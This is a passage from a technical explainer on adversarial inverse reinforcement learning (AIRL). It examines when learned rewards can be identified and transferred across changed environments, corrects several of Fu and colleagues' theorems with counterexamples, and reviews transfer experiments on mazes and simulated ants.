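Under both rewards, the best policy is to choose a every time and earn 1 per round trip. Suppose a new environment swaps the two actions, so that a leads to B and b leads to A. An agent with the true reward switches to b and still earns 1 per trip. An agent with the folded reward keeps choosing a, because its learned reward for a is still +1, and loses 1 of true reward on every trip. The next-state form would prevent this, because after the swap it gives −1 for a and +1 for b.

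With a discount factor of 0.9 instead, the true return from S is 4.74 for always choosing b and −4.74 for always choosing a. The folded reward thus has a suboptimality of 9.47, the largest possible in this environment. Choosing at random would earn 0 on average, so the agent would do better without the learned reward. AIRL addresses this by making the learned reward depend only on the state, so it cannot reward a and b differently.

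### Transitions that never happened

Defining rewards over next states makes shaping harmless but introduces a different ambiguity, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. This is any change to r(s,a,s′) that keeps its average over next states the same under the source dynamics. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. A reward of 2 for either outcome has an average of 2, and so does a reward of −13 for X and 17 for Y. The demonstrator behaves identically under both rewards. If the action leads to X 90% of the time in the target environment, the first reward still averages 2, but the second averages −10.

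Skalse and colleagues prove that this effect can be arbitrarily large. If an action's transition probabilities differ between source and target, then for any expected value we choose in the target, some redistributed reward has that value and still fits the demonstrations perfectly. The reward must keep its old average under the source probabilities and have the chosen average under the target probabilities. These requirements give two equations for the rewards of the possible next states, which always have a solution because the two sets of probabilities differ.

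A transition that is impossible in the source environment is the extreme case. In the original maze, moving right from cell 2 never leaves the agent in cell 2, so the demonstrations are compatible with a reward of 100 for that transition. Once the new wall blocks the move, an agent with this reward will push against the wall forever.

Redistributing reward requires a reward function that can depend on the next state. Rewards of the form r(s,a) rule this out, but shaping can still be absorbed into the rewards for actions. Neither form guarantees transfer unless the reward is restricted further.

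### Unvisited states and perfect demonstrators

The results for policies assume that the observer knows what the demonstrator would do in every state, but recordings only cover the states that the demonstrator visited. A soft-optimal demonstrator eventually tries every action, so with unlimited data the only further gap is in states that nobody can reach from the start. Cao and colleagues note that the rewards of such states are impossible to identify. But trying every action can take a long time. At a temperature of 0.1, a soft-optimal demonstrator in the maze goes down from cell 1 less than once in a million visits to that cell.

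Suppose that every recording runs 1, 2, 3, and that the learned reward is 1 in cell 3, 0.95 in cell 5 and zero elsewhere. In the original maze, going from cell 1 to cell 5 and staying there is worth 0.81 × 9.5 = 7.70. The goal is worth 8.1, so the demonstrated route is still the best. With the new wall, the only way to the goal passes through cell 5 and is worth 7.33 under the learned reward, less than the 7.70 for staying in cell 5. The agent therefore stops there and never receives any true reward. This learned reward depends only on the state, so AIRL's restriction would not exclude it. Skalse and colleagues show that for an optimal demonstrator, the rewards in unvisited states are almost unconstrained, and only have to be low enough that leaving the demonstrated route is no better than following it.

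Even in the states it does visit, an optimal demonstrator reveals only which actions are best. Cao and colleagues point out that a constant reward fits any such demonstrator, since it makes every action optimal. Skalse and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the demonstrator takes every optimal action with some probability. Even then, a reward fits whenever there is a function Ψ over states such that

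expected value of [r(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the demonstrator's optimal actions and for no others. Here Ψ is a value function, as free as v in Theorem 1, and the gap between the two sides can be any positive number for each of the other actions. If every state has a single best action, a reward of the form r(s,a) has n free values and n(k − 1) free gaps, or nk free numbers in total. The demonstrations then only impose inequalities on the reward and do not fix any of its numbers exactly.

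Skalse and colleagues collected these results in a catalogue of invariances. For each kind of data, it lists the changes to a reward that even an unlimited amount of that data would not reveal.

| Data from the source environment | Changes that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Soft-optimal policy in every state | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states |
| Paths of a soft-optimal demonstrator | The same, plus any change to unreachable transitions |
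| Optimal policy in every state, including all ties | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions everywhere |
| Paths of an optimal demonstrator, including all ties | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in visited states |
| Noisy comparisons between pieces of paths | Any change to impossible transitions |

In the last row, a person repeatedly chooses the better of two pieces of behaviour and makes more mistakes when the two total rewards are close. The pieces can be as short as one transition, so these comparisons can detect potential shaping, which demonstrations cannot. They still give no information about the reward for a push that ends in cell 2, because that transition is impossible until the wall moves.

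An agent can find an optimal policy in the source environment despite these ambiguities, but in a target environment the outcome depends on which of the fitting rewards the algorithm returns. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most existing methods return an arbitrary one and treat it as the true reward. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit. In the three-state example with swapped actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and only the true and folded rewards as candidates, this policy chooses a and b with equal probability, and its loss is 4.74 whichever reward is true. To do better, the observer needs either demonstrations from another environment or an assumption about the form of the reward.

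## How does AIRL try to separate the reward from the dynamics, and when does its proof hold?

The full version of AIRL splits f into two parts, one for the reward and one for the value of future states, to avoid learning a reward that only copies the demonstrator. Fu and colleagues support this design with three theorems. The one about AIRL itself holds in deterministic environments that meet a condition on how the states connect. The two more general ones are false as stated, but a narrower version of each is true.

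### The structured discriminator

The full discriminator takes the next state as an additional input:

D(s,a,s′) = exp(f(s,a,s′)) / (exp(f(s,a,s′)) + π(a|s))

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Both g and h are learned functions that assign a number to each state. The terms with h have the next-state form of potential shaping, with h as the potential. In their continuous control tasks, Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g and a small neural network for h. Training repeats four steps:

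1. Run the current policy and record its transitions (s, a, s′).
2. Adjust g and h so that D better separates the demonstrator's transitions from the learner's. Fu and colleagues include transitions from the previous 20 iterations, so that the reward does not fit only the latest policy.
3. Give the learner a reward of log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π, for each transition.
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning method.

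After training, the user keeps g and discards h and the policy. A new policy then trains on g alone in the target environment.

The maze shows how the split is meant to work. Ignoring the entropy bonus, moving right from cell 1 has an advantage of 0 and moving down has an advantage of −1.54. A state-only g has the same value for both moves, so the difference has to come from h. If h equals the value of each cell under the best policy, then γh(s′) is 8.1 for moving to cell 2 and 6.56 for moving to cell 4, a difference of 1.54. That leaves g equal to the true reward, which is 1 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere.

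### Three theorems

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics, if both rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. A reward that causes even a tiny loss under one of the dynamics does not qualify, and Fu and colleagues leave a graded version of the definition to future work.

The theorems also need the decomposability condition. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If X is linked to Y and Y to Z, then X is also linked to Z. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked to each other.

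| Result | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 5.1 | The true and learned rewards are state-only and have the same optimal policy in a decomposable source environment | The learned reward is disentangled under all dynamics |
| Theorem 5.2 | The true reward is state-only and the learned reward is disentangled under all dynamics | The learned reward is state-only |
| Theorem C.1 | The true reward is state-only, the source is deterministic and decomposable, and AIRL has found the best f | g is the true reward plus a constant, and h is the value function plus a constant |

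Theorem 5.1 applies to any method that returns a state-only reward. Theorem C.1 is specific to AIRL.

### Why the proofs work without randomness

To prove Theorem 5.1, let r be the true reward, r′ the learned one, and V and V′ their soft value functions. Both rewards give the same policy in the source environment, so they differ by the state-action form of potential shaping, with the potential φ(s) = V(s) − V′(s). For every state and action,

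r′(s) − r(s) = γE[φ(s′)|s,a] − φ(s)

Moving φ(s) to the other side gives

γE[φ(s′)|s,a] = r′(s) − r(s) + φ(s)

The right-hand side does not depend on the action, so every action available in a state must lead to the same expected φ. In a deterministic environment, each action has only one next state, so all the states the agent can reach in one step from s have the same φ.

In the maze, an agent in cell 1 can move to cell 2 or cell 4, or stay in cell 1 by pushing against a wall, so φ is the same in cells 1, 2 and 4. From cell 2 it can reach cells 1, 2 and 3, so cell 3 has the same value too. The moves available from cell 4 add cell 5 to the group, and those from cell 6 add cell 6. All six cells therefore share one value c, and the learned reward is r(s) − (1 − γ)c. The unrestricted reward had five free numbers that could make transfer fail, and the state-only restriction removes all of them.

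The proof of Theorem C.1 is similar. At the optimum f is the demonstrator's advantage, which in a deterministic environment is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). For every transition that can occur,

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Collecting the terms for each state gives

[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)]

The left side depends only on the current state, so V − h is the same for all successors of that state. The chains of links extend this equality to the whole environment, so h = V + c and g = r + (1 − γ)c for some constant c.

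Fu and colleagues state the lemma behind this step for all pairs of states, but if the equation held for all pairs, no linking condition would be needed. Gleave and Toyer restate the lemma for transitions that can occur and add determinism to the assumptions of Theorem 5.1. They caution that C.1 describes AIRL at its global optimum, which training may not reach.

The leftover constant is harmless only if it applies at every step forever. In the theory, when an episode ends, the agent stays in a final absorbing state, which needs its own reward. Gleave and Toyer point out that AIRL's loss omits this state, so AIRL cannot learn its reward, and that implementations often wrongly treat that reward as zero. Suppose the maze episode ends after one step in cell 3, where the reward is 1. If the learned reward is 0.2 too high in every cell and zero after the end, the direct route is worth 1.35 but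 wandering forever is worth 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the agent avoids the goal.

### What the decomposability condition excludes

Gleave and Toyer give the example of a grid coloured like a checkerboard, where every action moves the agent to an adjacent cell. A cell's successors all have the opposite colour, so cells of the same colour are linked to each other, but cells of different colours are not.

Take a potential of 0 on black cells and 1 on white cells, with γ = 0.9. A move from black to white adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and a move from white to black adds 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The current colour alone determines the added amount, so the shaped reward is still state-only. Suppose the true goal is a white cell that pays 1 per visit:

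| Cell | True reward | Added by shaping | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (white) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Other white cells | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Black cells | 0 | +0.9 | 0.9 |

Over a whole path, the added amounts total 0 from a black start and −1 from a white start, whatever the agent does, so the demonstrator's behaviour fits both rewards equally well. AIRL's classifier cannot distinguish the two rewards either, because subtracting the colour potential from h leaves f unchanged on every possible transition.

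Now suppose the agent can stay where it is in the target environment. Under the learned reward, staying on a black cell has a value of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and staying on the goal has a value of 0. An agent that starts on a black cell next to the goal therefore stays on that cell and earns no true reward, although moving to the goal and staying there would earn 9. The ambiguity does not always cause harm. If the goal had been black, its learned reward would have been 1.9, and the agent would still have gone there.

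The colours are one case of a more general problem. If a robot's battery loses one unit per step whatever the robot does, two states with different charge levels never share a predecessor. Demonstrations then cannot show whether a full battery is rewarded for its own sake. If the target environment has a charger, an agent trained on the learned reward might never leave the charger.

Cao and colleagues give the general formula for changing the reward without changing behaviour in environments that are not decomposable. Such an environment has a group of states S₀ whose transitions all lead into a group S₁, where S₁ does not contain every state and can only be entered from S₀. Behaviour stays the same if any number c is added to the reward in S₀ and c/γ is subtracted in S₁. States in both groups get both changes. In the checkerboard, c is 0.9.

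Letting the agent stay in place in even one cell of the source environment fixes the problem, because it links the two colours. But with only one such cell, the reward estimate depends on how often the demonstrator stays there. After the demonstrator has stayed 100 times, the logarithm of the staying frequency has a standard error of about 0.1. An error of that size shifts the reward of every black cell by 0.1 and of every white cell by 0.11 in the opposite direction.

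It is unclear how many standard benchmarks satisfy the condition. Fu and colleagues say that all the environments in their experiments satisfy it. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether it holds for robot simulations in MuJoCo (a physics simulator) or for Atari games.

### Random transitions break Theorem 5.1

The proof of Theorem 5.1 holds only if the environment is deterministic, which the theorem does not assume. The equation for φ only requires every action to lead to the same expected φ. Fu and colleagues conclude from it that all successor states have the same φ, which does not follow when an action has several possible outcomes.

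A counterexample needs only two states, L and R, and two actions. In the source environment, both actions lead to L or R with equal probability from either state, so the environment is decomposable. The true reward is 1 in L and 0 in R. Since the actions have no effect, a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses each of them half the time under any state-only reward. A learned reward of 0 in L and 1 in R therefore meets every assumption of the theorem. Here φ is 1 in L and −1 in R, so it is not constant, but its average after either action is 0.

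In the target environment, one action always leads to L and the other to R. The true reward favours L, but the learned reward favours R. With γ = 0.9, an agent trained on the learned reward loses 9 from either starting state, the largest possible loss.

Cao and colleagues make the related objection that Fu and colleagues do not state precisely what role the choice of actions plays in the condition, and that on some readings the condition is too weak. Their counterexample is an environment with a single action that can lead to any state. This environment is decomposable, but the agent has no choices, so watching it reveals nothing about its reward.

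The theorem can also fail when the actions do matter. Suppose that in every state a safe action leads to Z, and a gamble leads to X or Y with equal probability. The true reward is 3 in X, 0 in Y and 1 in Z. At a temperature of 1, the demonstrator gambles 61% of the time. It would do the same if the rewards of X and Y were swapped, because the gamble's average reward would be the same. The demonstrations show that the demonstrator prefers the gamble, but not whether it prefers X or Y. If the agent can choose between X and Y in the target environment, the swapped reward will make it favor Y, where the true reward is 0.

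### The exact condition for state-only rewards

Cao and colleagues replace the linking condition with one that covers random transitions. Pick any action a₀ as a reference. If at least one state-only reward fits the policy, the demonstrations determine it up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only solutions v of

Σ [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a₀)] v(s′) = 0 for every state s and action a

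The proof of Theorem 5.1 requires a potential to be constant if, in every state, its expected next value is the same under all actions. In the coin example, T is the same for both actions, so any potential v has the same expected next value under both, even if v is not constant. On the checkerboard, the colour is a non-constant potential whose expected next value is the same under all actions.

With n states and k actions, the condition gives n(k − 1) equations for n numbers, one of which is always free. Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on small environments with 16 states, 4 actions and random transition matrices, which gives 48 equations for 15 unknown differences. For almost any randomly drawn matrices, constants are the only solutions, so random transitions do not usually prevent identification. The failures come from special structure, such as actions that have the same effect or the same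 gamble on offer in every state. In an environment close to such a structure, small errors in the estimated policy can still turn into large errors in the reward.

Cao and colleagues also show when the simpler linking condition, decomposability, is enough. In a deterministic environment, the demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if the environment is decomposable. The same is true of a random environment if each state has at least as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states. The gamble example doesn't meet this requirement because it has three possible next states but only two actions.

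### AIRL can miss a reward that the data determine

These conditions describe what an ideal observer could work out from the demonstrations. AIRL's discriminator has a further problem when transitions are random, because its f depends only on the current and next states, while the advantage depends on the action. Gleave and Toyer point out that two actions can lead to the same next state and still have different advantages, in which case no f of this form is correct for both.

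Suppose that from either state, action a leads to X 90% of the time and to Y otherwise, and action b does the reverse. The true reward is 1.93 in X and 0 in Y, γ is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. A soft-optimal demonstrator then chooses a 80% of the time. With two independent actions and two next states, the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant, by Cao and colleagues' result.

For D to be 0.5 everywhere once the learner matches the demonstrator, f would have to be log 0.8 = −0.22 after action a and log 0.2 = −1.61 after action b. But f has only one value for arriving at X, and both actions can lead there. The values that minimise the classifier's loss are about −0.26 for X and −1.20 for Y. The soft-optimal policy for these values chooses a only 68% of the time, so the next policy updates move the learner away from the demonstrator. With these values, the reward gap between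 X and Y in g is 1.05 instead of 1.93. X still has the higher reward, but a gap that is too small can change decisions that involve a trade-off between X and something else.

Fu and colleagues suggest treating f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage in environments with random transitions. If g and h are the true reward and value function, the average of f over next states equals the advantage. However, minimising the classifier's loss does not fit that average, so it does not recover the true g and h.

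One possible repair is to average h over next states inside the discriminator:

f(s,a) = g(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a)h(s′) − h(s)

This f equals the advantage when g is the true reward and h is the value function, even if transitions are random. However, the algorithm needs an estimate of T, which AIRL does not require. f also now depends on the source dynamics, so only g is safe to use in the target environment.

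Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) take this general approach in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*. They estimate a transition model, use it in the reward shaping, and prove bounds on the error in the reward and on the resulting difference in performance. In MuJoCo locomotion tasks, they report better performance than existing methods when transitions are random and competitive performance when they are deterministic, with significantly better sample efficiency. They call their results on several Atari games with random transitions promising. Performance in a random environment is a different measure from the transfer test.

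### The random-matrix analysis

A different reply to the criticism of AIRL's condition is that large environments almost always permit transfer. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the decomposability condition overly restrictive and hard to verify. They replace it with a condition on the matrix P, which contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state when the agent follows the optimal policy:

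rank(P − I) = number of states − 1

Here I is the identity matrix. Since the true P is usually unknown, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou treat it as random, drawing each row from a flat Dirichlet distribution so that every set of transition probabilities is equally likely. They prove that as the number of states grows, one singular value of P − I is zero and the others are close to 1, so the rank condition holds with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states gave results consistent with this, and the proof extends to environments with a limited number of obstacles. They therefore conclude that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside AIRL, not from AIRL's framework.

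The rank condition cannot support that conclusion, because P averages over the demonstrator's actions. An observer can learn a reward from choices only if the actions have different effects, and P doesn't show whether they do. The coin example satisfies the condition, since P has 0.5 in every entry and P − I has rank 1. So does any checkerboard on which the agent can reach every cell from every other. The demonstrations don't determine the reward in either case.

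The proof has a gap in the step used to conclude that φ is constant. It derives the system (γP − I)φ = b, where b = r′ − r is the error in the learned reward. It then uses the solutions for b = 0, which are constant in the limit as γ approaches 1. But b is unknown, so setting it to zero assumes what the proof is meant to show.

The flat prior is also a poor model of most environments, since it lets an agent jump from any state to any other. Suppose each action's transition probabilities were drawn from this prior in an environment with 900 states, whose values had a standard deviation of 1. The expected next values of two actions would typically differ by only about 0.05. With γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, a soft-optimal demonstrator would choose the better action about 51% of the time. An observer would need a great many demonstrations to learn from such choices, even though the rank condition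 holds.

### Theorem 5.2 and rewards over next states

According to Theorem 5.2, a reward that is disentangled under all dynamics must be state-only. But next-state shaping can make a reward depend on the next state while preserving the optimal policy under all dynamics. AIRL's own f is a counterexample. It is g plus next-state shaping, so if g is disentangled, f is too.

Fu and colleagues' proof of Theorem 5.2 relies on the three-state example, whose shaped reward depends on the state and action. The example shows that one such reward fails, but the theorem covers every reward that is not state-only, including those that depend on the next state.

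A narrower version of the theorem is true. If the true reward is state-only, a reward that is disentangled under all dynamics cannot depend on the action, though it can depend on the next state. To prove this, consider dynamics under which all actions in state s lead to the same next state s′. The agent is indifferent between these actions under the true reward, so it must also be indifferent under a disentangled reward r′. This means r′(s,a,s′) is the same for every action a, and the argument works for any s and s′.

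### When the true reward depends on actions

All three theorems assume that the true reward depends only on the state. Many real rewards also depend on the action, because actions can use fuel or require effort. A state-only g then either fails to fit the demonstrations or fits them with a reward that differs from the true one.

The first case arises when two actions lead to the same next state but one earns 1 less reward. A soft-optimal demonstrator with a temperature of 1 takes the higher-reward action 73% of the time. Under any state-only reward the two actions are equally good, so the learner chooses each half the time. On the simulated half-cheetah, one of Fu and colleagues' imitation tasks, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 when the reward could depend on actions. The state-only score may be lower partly because a state-only reward can't include a penalty on actions.

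Cao and colleagues turn this into a test. A state-only reward that explains the observed policy exists if and only if some function v satisfies

λ[log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)] = γ Σ [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a₀)] v(s′) for every s and a

In the maze this gives 18 equations for 6 unknowns, so for most policies the equations have no exact solution. In those cases, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution for v, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small.

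A policy can also pass the test when the true reward depends on actions. In the three-state example, action a leads from S to A, action b leads from S to B, and the agent then returns to S. Suppose the true reward is now −1 for taking action b and 0 otherwise. A state-only reward of −1.11 in B and 0 elsewhere explains the demonstrator's choices perfectly when γ is 0.9, since 0.9 × 1.11 = 1. If a target environment swaps the actions, the true reward still favours a. An agent with the learned reward chooses b to avoid B, so it receives −1 on every round trip and its discounted return from S is −5.26, the lowest possible. The state-only restriction protected the agent from the swap in Fu and colleagues' version of this environment, but here it causes the failure because it assigns the penalty for an action to the state where that action used to lead.

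If g can depend on actions, it can represent such costs, but it can also absorb the whole advantage and copy the demonstrator again. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic environments where the demonstrator has a deadline. Cao and colleagues, who extended this work to random transitions, say the key assumptions are a finite horizon and a reward that does not change over time.

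A deadline helps because no later rewards remain at the last step, so the demonstrator's action frequencies there depend only on the actions' immediate rewards. One step earlier, they also depend on the value of the next state. Comparing the two steps therefore shows how the values of the possible next states differ, even if the reward depends on actions.

Cao and colleagues give a sufficient condition for deterministic environments. The agent must be able to reach every state from the start, and two loops through the starting state must have lengths with no common factor greater than 1. An action that leaves the agent in the starting state also meets the loop requirement. In the maze, pushing against a wall in cell 1 is such an action. The farthest cell is three moves away, so by their bound a deadline of four steps is enough. The checkerboard without a stay action fails again, because every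 loop on it has an even length.

The method requires the demonstrator to know the deadline and adjust its behaviour to it at every step. The observer has to know the demonstrator's policy at each step, as well as any reward given at the end.

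## Have AIRL rewards transferred in experiments?

State-only AIRL rewards transferred in all three tests that Fu and colleagues ran, although in the hardest one the new policy scored less than half as much as a policy trained on the true reward. A second group repeated two of these tests with similar results. The evidence comes from only a few tasks, and the papers differ in what they transfer to the new environment.

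*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) used the same design as Fu and colleagues, training a new policy on the learned reward in the target environment. *oIRL* (Venuto, Precup and colleagues, 2020) tested similar robots and mazes but transferred the trained policy itself, so its scores do not measure the quality of a reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) tested only imitation, in the source environment.

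| Study | Carried to the target | What changes | Policy optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Learned reward | Transition matrix, maze wall, ant's legs | Soft value iteration, TRPO |
| Qureshi and colleagues | Learned reward | Maze wall, ant's legs | TRPO |
| Venuto and colleagues | Learned policy | Ant's legs, maze layout | PPO with options |
| Zhang and colleagues | Learned reward | Maze walls, ant's legs | PPO, SAC |
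| Tucker and colleagues | Nothing | Nothing | PPO |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a simpler relative of TRPO. Both learn from data that the current policy has just collected, while SAC also reuses older data.

### Small random environments

Fu and colleagues began with environments small enough to solve exactly. Each had 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities, and gave a reward of 1 for any action taken in state 0. They ran AIRL with a state-only reward and with a reward that could also depend on the action. They then changed the transition probabilities and computed the best policy for each learned reward.

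The state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and its policy did as well in the new environment as the policy for the true reward. The state-action version recovered a shaped advantage, and its policy was only slightly better than choosing actions at random. An agent trained on that advantage copies the demonstrator's choices, which are unrelated to where actions lead once the transitions have been randomly redrawn.

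The theorem about AIRL does not cover the state-only result, because it applies only to deterministic environments. But the test is easy to pass. Only one of the 16 states gives a reward, so the agent still goes to the right state if the learned reward is too small by some factor. AIRL can shrink the gaps between rewards when transitions are random, and this error would hardly show in the returns.

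### A moved wall and a disabled ant

The two larger tests used continuous control. In the first, a point mass had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training it had to go around a wall on the left side, but in the target maze it had to go around on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. New agents trained on the state-action rewards took the old path, which was now blocked. The policy GAIL had learned in the original maze also took the old path and scored −29.9.

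The second test changed the agent's body. The demonstrator was a four-legged simulated "ant" that ran forward. For the target environment, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled the two front legs. The healthy ant's best gait is to run sideways, but the disabled ant has to turn its body towards the direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs. The scores are means over five runs:

| Method | Score on the disabled ant |
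|---|---|
| TRPO trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy copied from the healthy ant | −58.8 |

Of these methods, only state-only AIRL produced an ant that moved forward. GAIL's policy was close to optimal on the healthy ant, so the change of body must have caused its failure. GAN-GCL's failure is little evidence about transfer, because the method had already learned rewards poorly in the source environment.

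AIRL's score of 130.3 is 41% of the score from the true reward, but this percentage depends on where the scale puts zero. AIRL also closed 51% of the gap between the copied GAIL policy's score and the score from the true reward. The learned reward was good enough to produce a new gait, but AIRL still scored well below the true reward on either measure.

The two tasks favour AIRL. In the maze the goal is a place, and the ant's task is mostly to maintain forward speed, which is part of its state. Both true rewards are therefore close to the state-only form that AIRL's theory requires. Neither test includes a target environment where penalties for actions determine which behaviour is best.

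The reward term g was also linear, with one weight for each input. If the inputs are raw positions and speeds, g can reward little besides being further along or moving faster in a given direction. Such a reward has no peak inside the maze, so it could not mark a goal in the middle of an open floor. Linearity rules out many wrong rewards that the state-only restriction alone would permit, which may explain part of the success.

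Fu and colleagues chose the hyperparameters by a grid search but did not say which score guided it. The score matters in a transfer test because a user who has only demonstrations can't tune a method by the true reward it earns in the target environment.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qureshi and colleagues reran AIRL on both tasks as a baseline for their own method, empowerment-regularised AIRL (EAIRL). They ran five trials and reported standard deviations:

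| Reward used for training | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −4.98 ± 0.29 | 432.66 ± 14.38 |
| AIRL, state-only | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 175.51 ± 27.31 |
| AIRL, state-action | −19.28 ± 2.03 | 46.12 ± 14.37 |
| EAIRL, state-action | −7.01 ± 0.61 | 348.43 ± 43.17 |

The raw ant scores are higher than in the original paper, but the score for training on the true reward is also 37% higher. State-only AIRL again reached 41% of that score. In the maze, it closed 78% of the gap between the scores for the state-action reward and the true reward. Comparing the two versions of AIRL gives the cleanest evidence that the state-only restriction helps, because the rest of the method stays the same and the gaps between their scores are many times larger than the spread between trials.

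This rerun also weakens the worry about linear rewards. Qureshi and colleagues report a reward network with two layers of 32 units. If their AIRL baseline used it too, a much more flexible reward transferred about as well on the ant as the linear one did.

They attribute the shortfall to the missing action penalty. The true reward penalises high torques, and they report that the ant trained on the state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. Their imitation results support this explanation. On the healthy ant, the policy from state-only AIRL scored 271 against the demonstrator's 935, or 29%. Much of the loss on the disabled ant may therefore be unrelated to the change of body. To separate the effect of the new body from the flaws in the reward, an experimenter would have to train a new policy on the learned reward in the source environment too, and compare the losses in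 the two environments.

### Empowerment in place of a free shaping term

EAIRL allows the reward to depend on actions and still reached 81% of the true-reward score on the disabled ant. It does so by changing the shaping term. AIRL's h is free to take any value in each state, while EAIRL uses a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much the agent's choice of action affects where it ends up:

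Φ(s) = the largest possible mutual information between the action and the next state

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different next states the agent can reach in one step. In the six-cell maze, the agent can move to either of two neighbours or stay put in every cell except the goal, so empowerment in those cells is log 3 = 1.10. At the goal, every action leads to the same state, so empowerment is log 1 = 0.

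Outcomes in a continuous task can't be counted, so EAIRL trains a second network to predict which action led from one state to the next. Where its predictions are accurate, actions have distinct effects and empowerment is high. The discriminator uses f = r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the policy receives a bonus for reaching states with high empowerment. Qureshi and colleagues argue that the bonus keeps the learner from overfitting the demonstrations and so leads to a more general reward.

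This construction does not guarantee transfer. If the learner matches the demonstrator, f is the demonstrator's advantage, and the learned r is the true reward plus a shaping term assigned to actions and based on the difference between the value function and empowerment. This reward transfers safely only if that difference is constant, which it is not in the six-cell maze. Ignoring the entropy bonus, going right from cell 2 has an advantage of 0 and a learned reward of 0 + 1.10 − 0.9 × 0 = 1.10. After a wall closes that passage, an agent that keeps pushing against it collects 1.10 at every step, for a discounted total of 10.0 from cell 1, compared with −0.44 for the detour to the goal.

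In practice the empowerment bonus also changes the learner's policy, so training may not end at this point. EAIRL did score well on the two tasks, but there is no explanation for this that would predict success on a third.

### Option-based AIRL

Venuto and colleagues extended AIRL to options, which are small policies that each run for several steps before another takes over. Each option has its own discriminator and state-only reward, and a higher-level policy chooses among the options. This is meant to split a task, such as crossing a barrier and then walking to a goal, into parts that may be easier to reuse than the whole.

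They trained on the ordinary ant and then placed the finished policy in two altered bodies: a big ant with legs twice as long, and an amputated ant with one shortened leg. The scores are means over 100 runs:

| Policy | Big ant | Amputated ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −11.6 | 134.3 |
| Two options | 4.7 | 122.6 |
| Four options | −1.7 | 167.1 |
| PPO trained on the true reward | 142.9 | 335.4 |

Fu and colleagues trained a new policy for an ant with two disabled legs, and AIRL scored 130.3. Venuto and colleagues instead reused an old policy on an ant with one short leg, where AIRL scored 134.3, so the second result does not replicate the first. It suggests that shortening one leg is a mild enough change for the old gait to keep working to some extent. On the big ant, every transferred policy scored close to zero.

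In grid mazes, *oIRL* moved the gap in a lava barrier from the middle to the right-hand side. The AIRL policy scored 0.64 and the four-option policy 0.81, compared with 1.00 for training on the true reward. A second maze with a changed blockade was harder, with scores of 0.11 and 0.23. Options also helped in tasks where an altered ant had to walk through a maze or push a block out of the way. AIRL did worst when the big ant had to push the block, and there options raised the score from 0.02 to 0.55. These experiments give some evidence that options make a policy more portable. *oIRL* also claims that its learned rewards are robust, but testing this would require training new policies on them.

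### What the state-only restriction costs

The half-cheetah comparison mentioned earlier was one of four imitation tests. Fu and colleagues used 50 demonstrations per task, and Qureshi and colleagues, who ran the same four tasks, used 20. Each cell gives the first group's score and then the second's:

| Task | Demonstrator | AIRL with actions | AIRL state-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 1,811 / 2,140 | 1,840 / 1,826 | 892 / 121 |
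| Ant | 1,538 / 935 | 1,239 / 646 | 1,089 / 271 |
| Swimmer | 141 / 76 | 139 / 50 | 136 / 33 |
| Pendulum | −180 / −100 | −205 / −118 | −222 / −135 |

With actions included, AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL in both papers. The state-only version lost about half of its score on the half-cheetah in the original tests and nearly all of it in the rerun. On the other tasks, Fu and colleagues found only small losses, while Qureshi and colleagues found that the state-only version lost more than half of its score on the ant. The smaller number of demonstrations may contribute to this difference, but the experiments also differ in other settings.

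A random policy's score on the half-cheetah is almost certainly −988.4, although at least one copy of the original table gives it as 988.4, which would be higher than state-only AIRL's score. Random policies scored below zero on the other three tasks, and GAN-GCL scored −670.7 when it failed on the half-cheetah. With a random score of −988.4, state-only AIRL closed about two thirds of the gap between the random policy and the demonstrator.

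Poor imitation also undermines the theoretical case for transfer. The theorem about state-only rewards applies only if the learned reward reproduces the demonstrator's policy in the source environment, and on the half-cheetah it did not.

### The choice of policy optimiser

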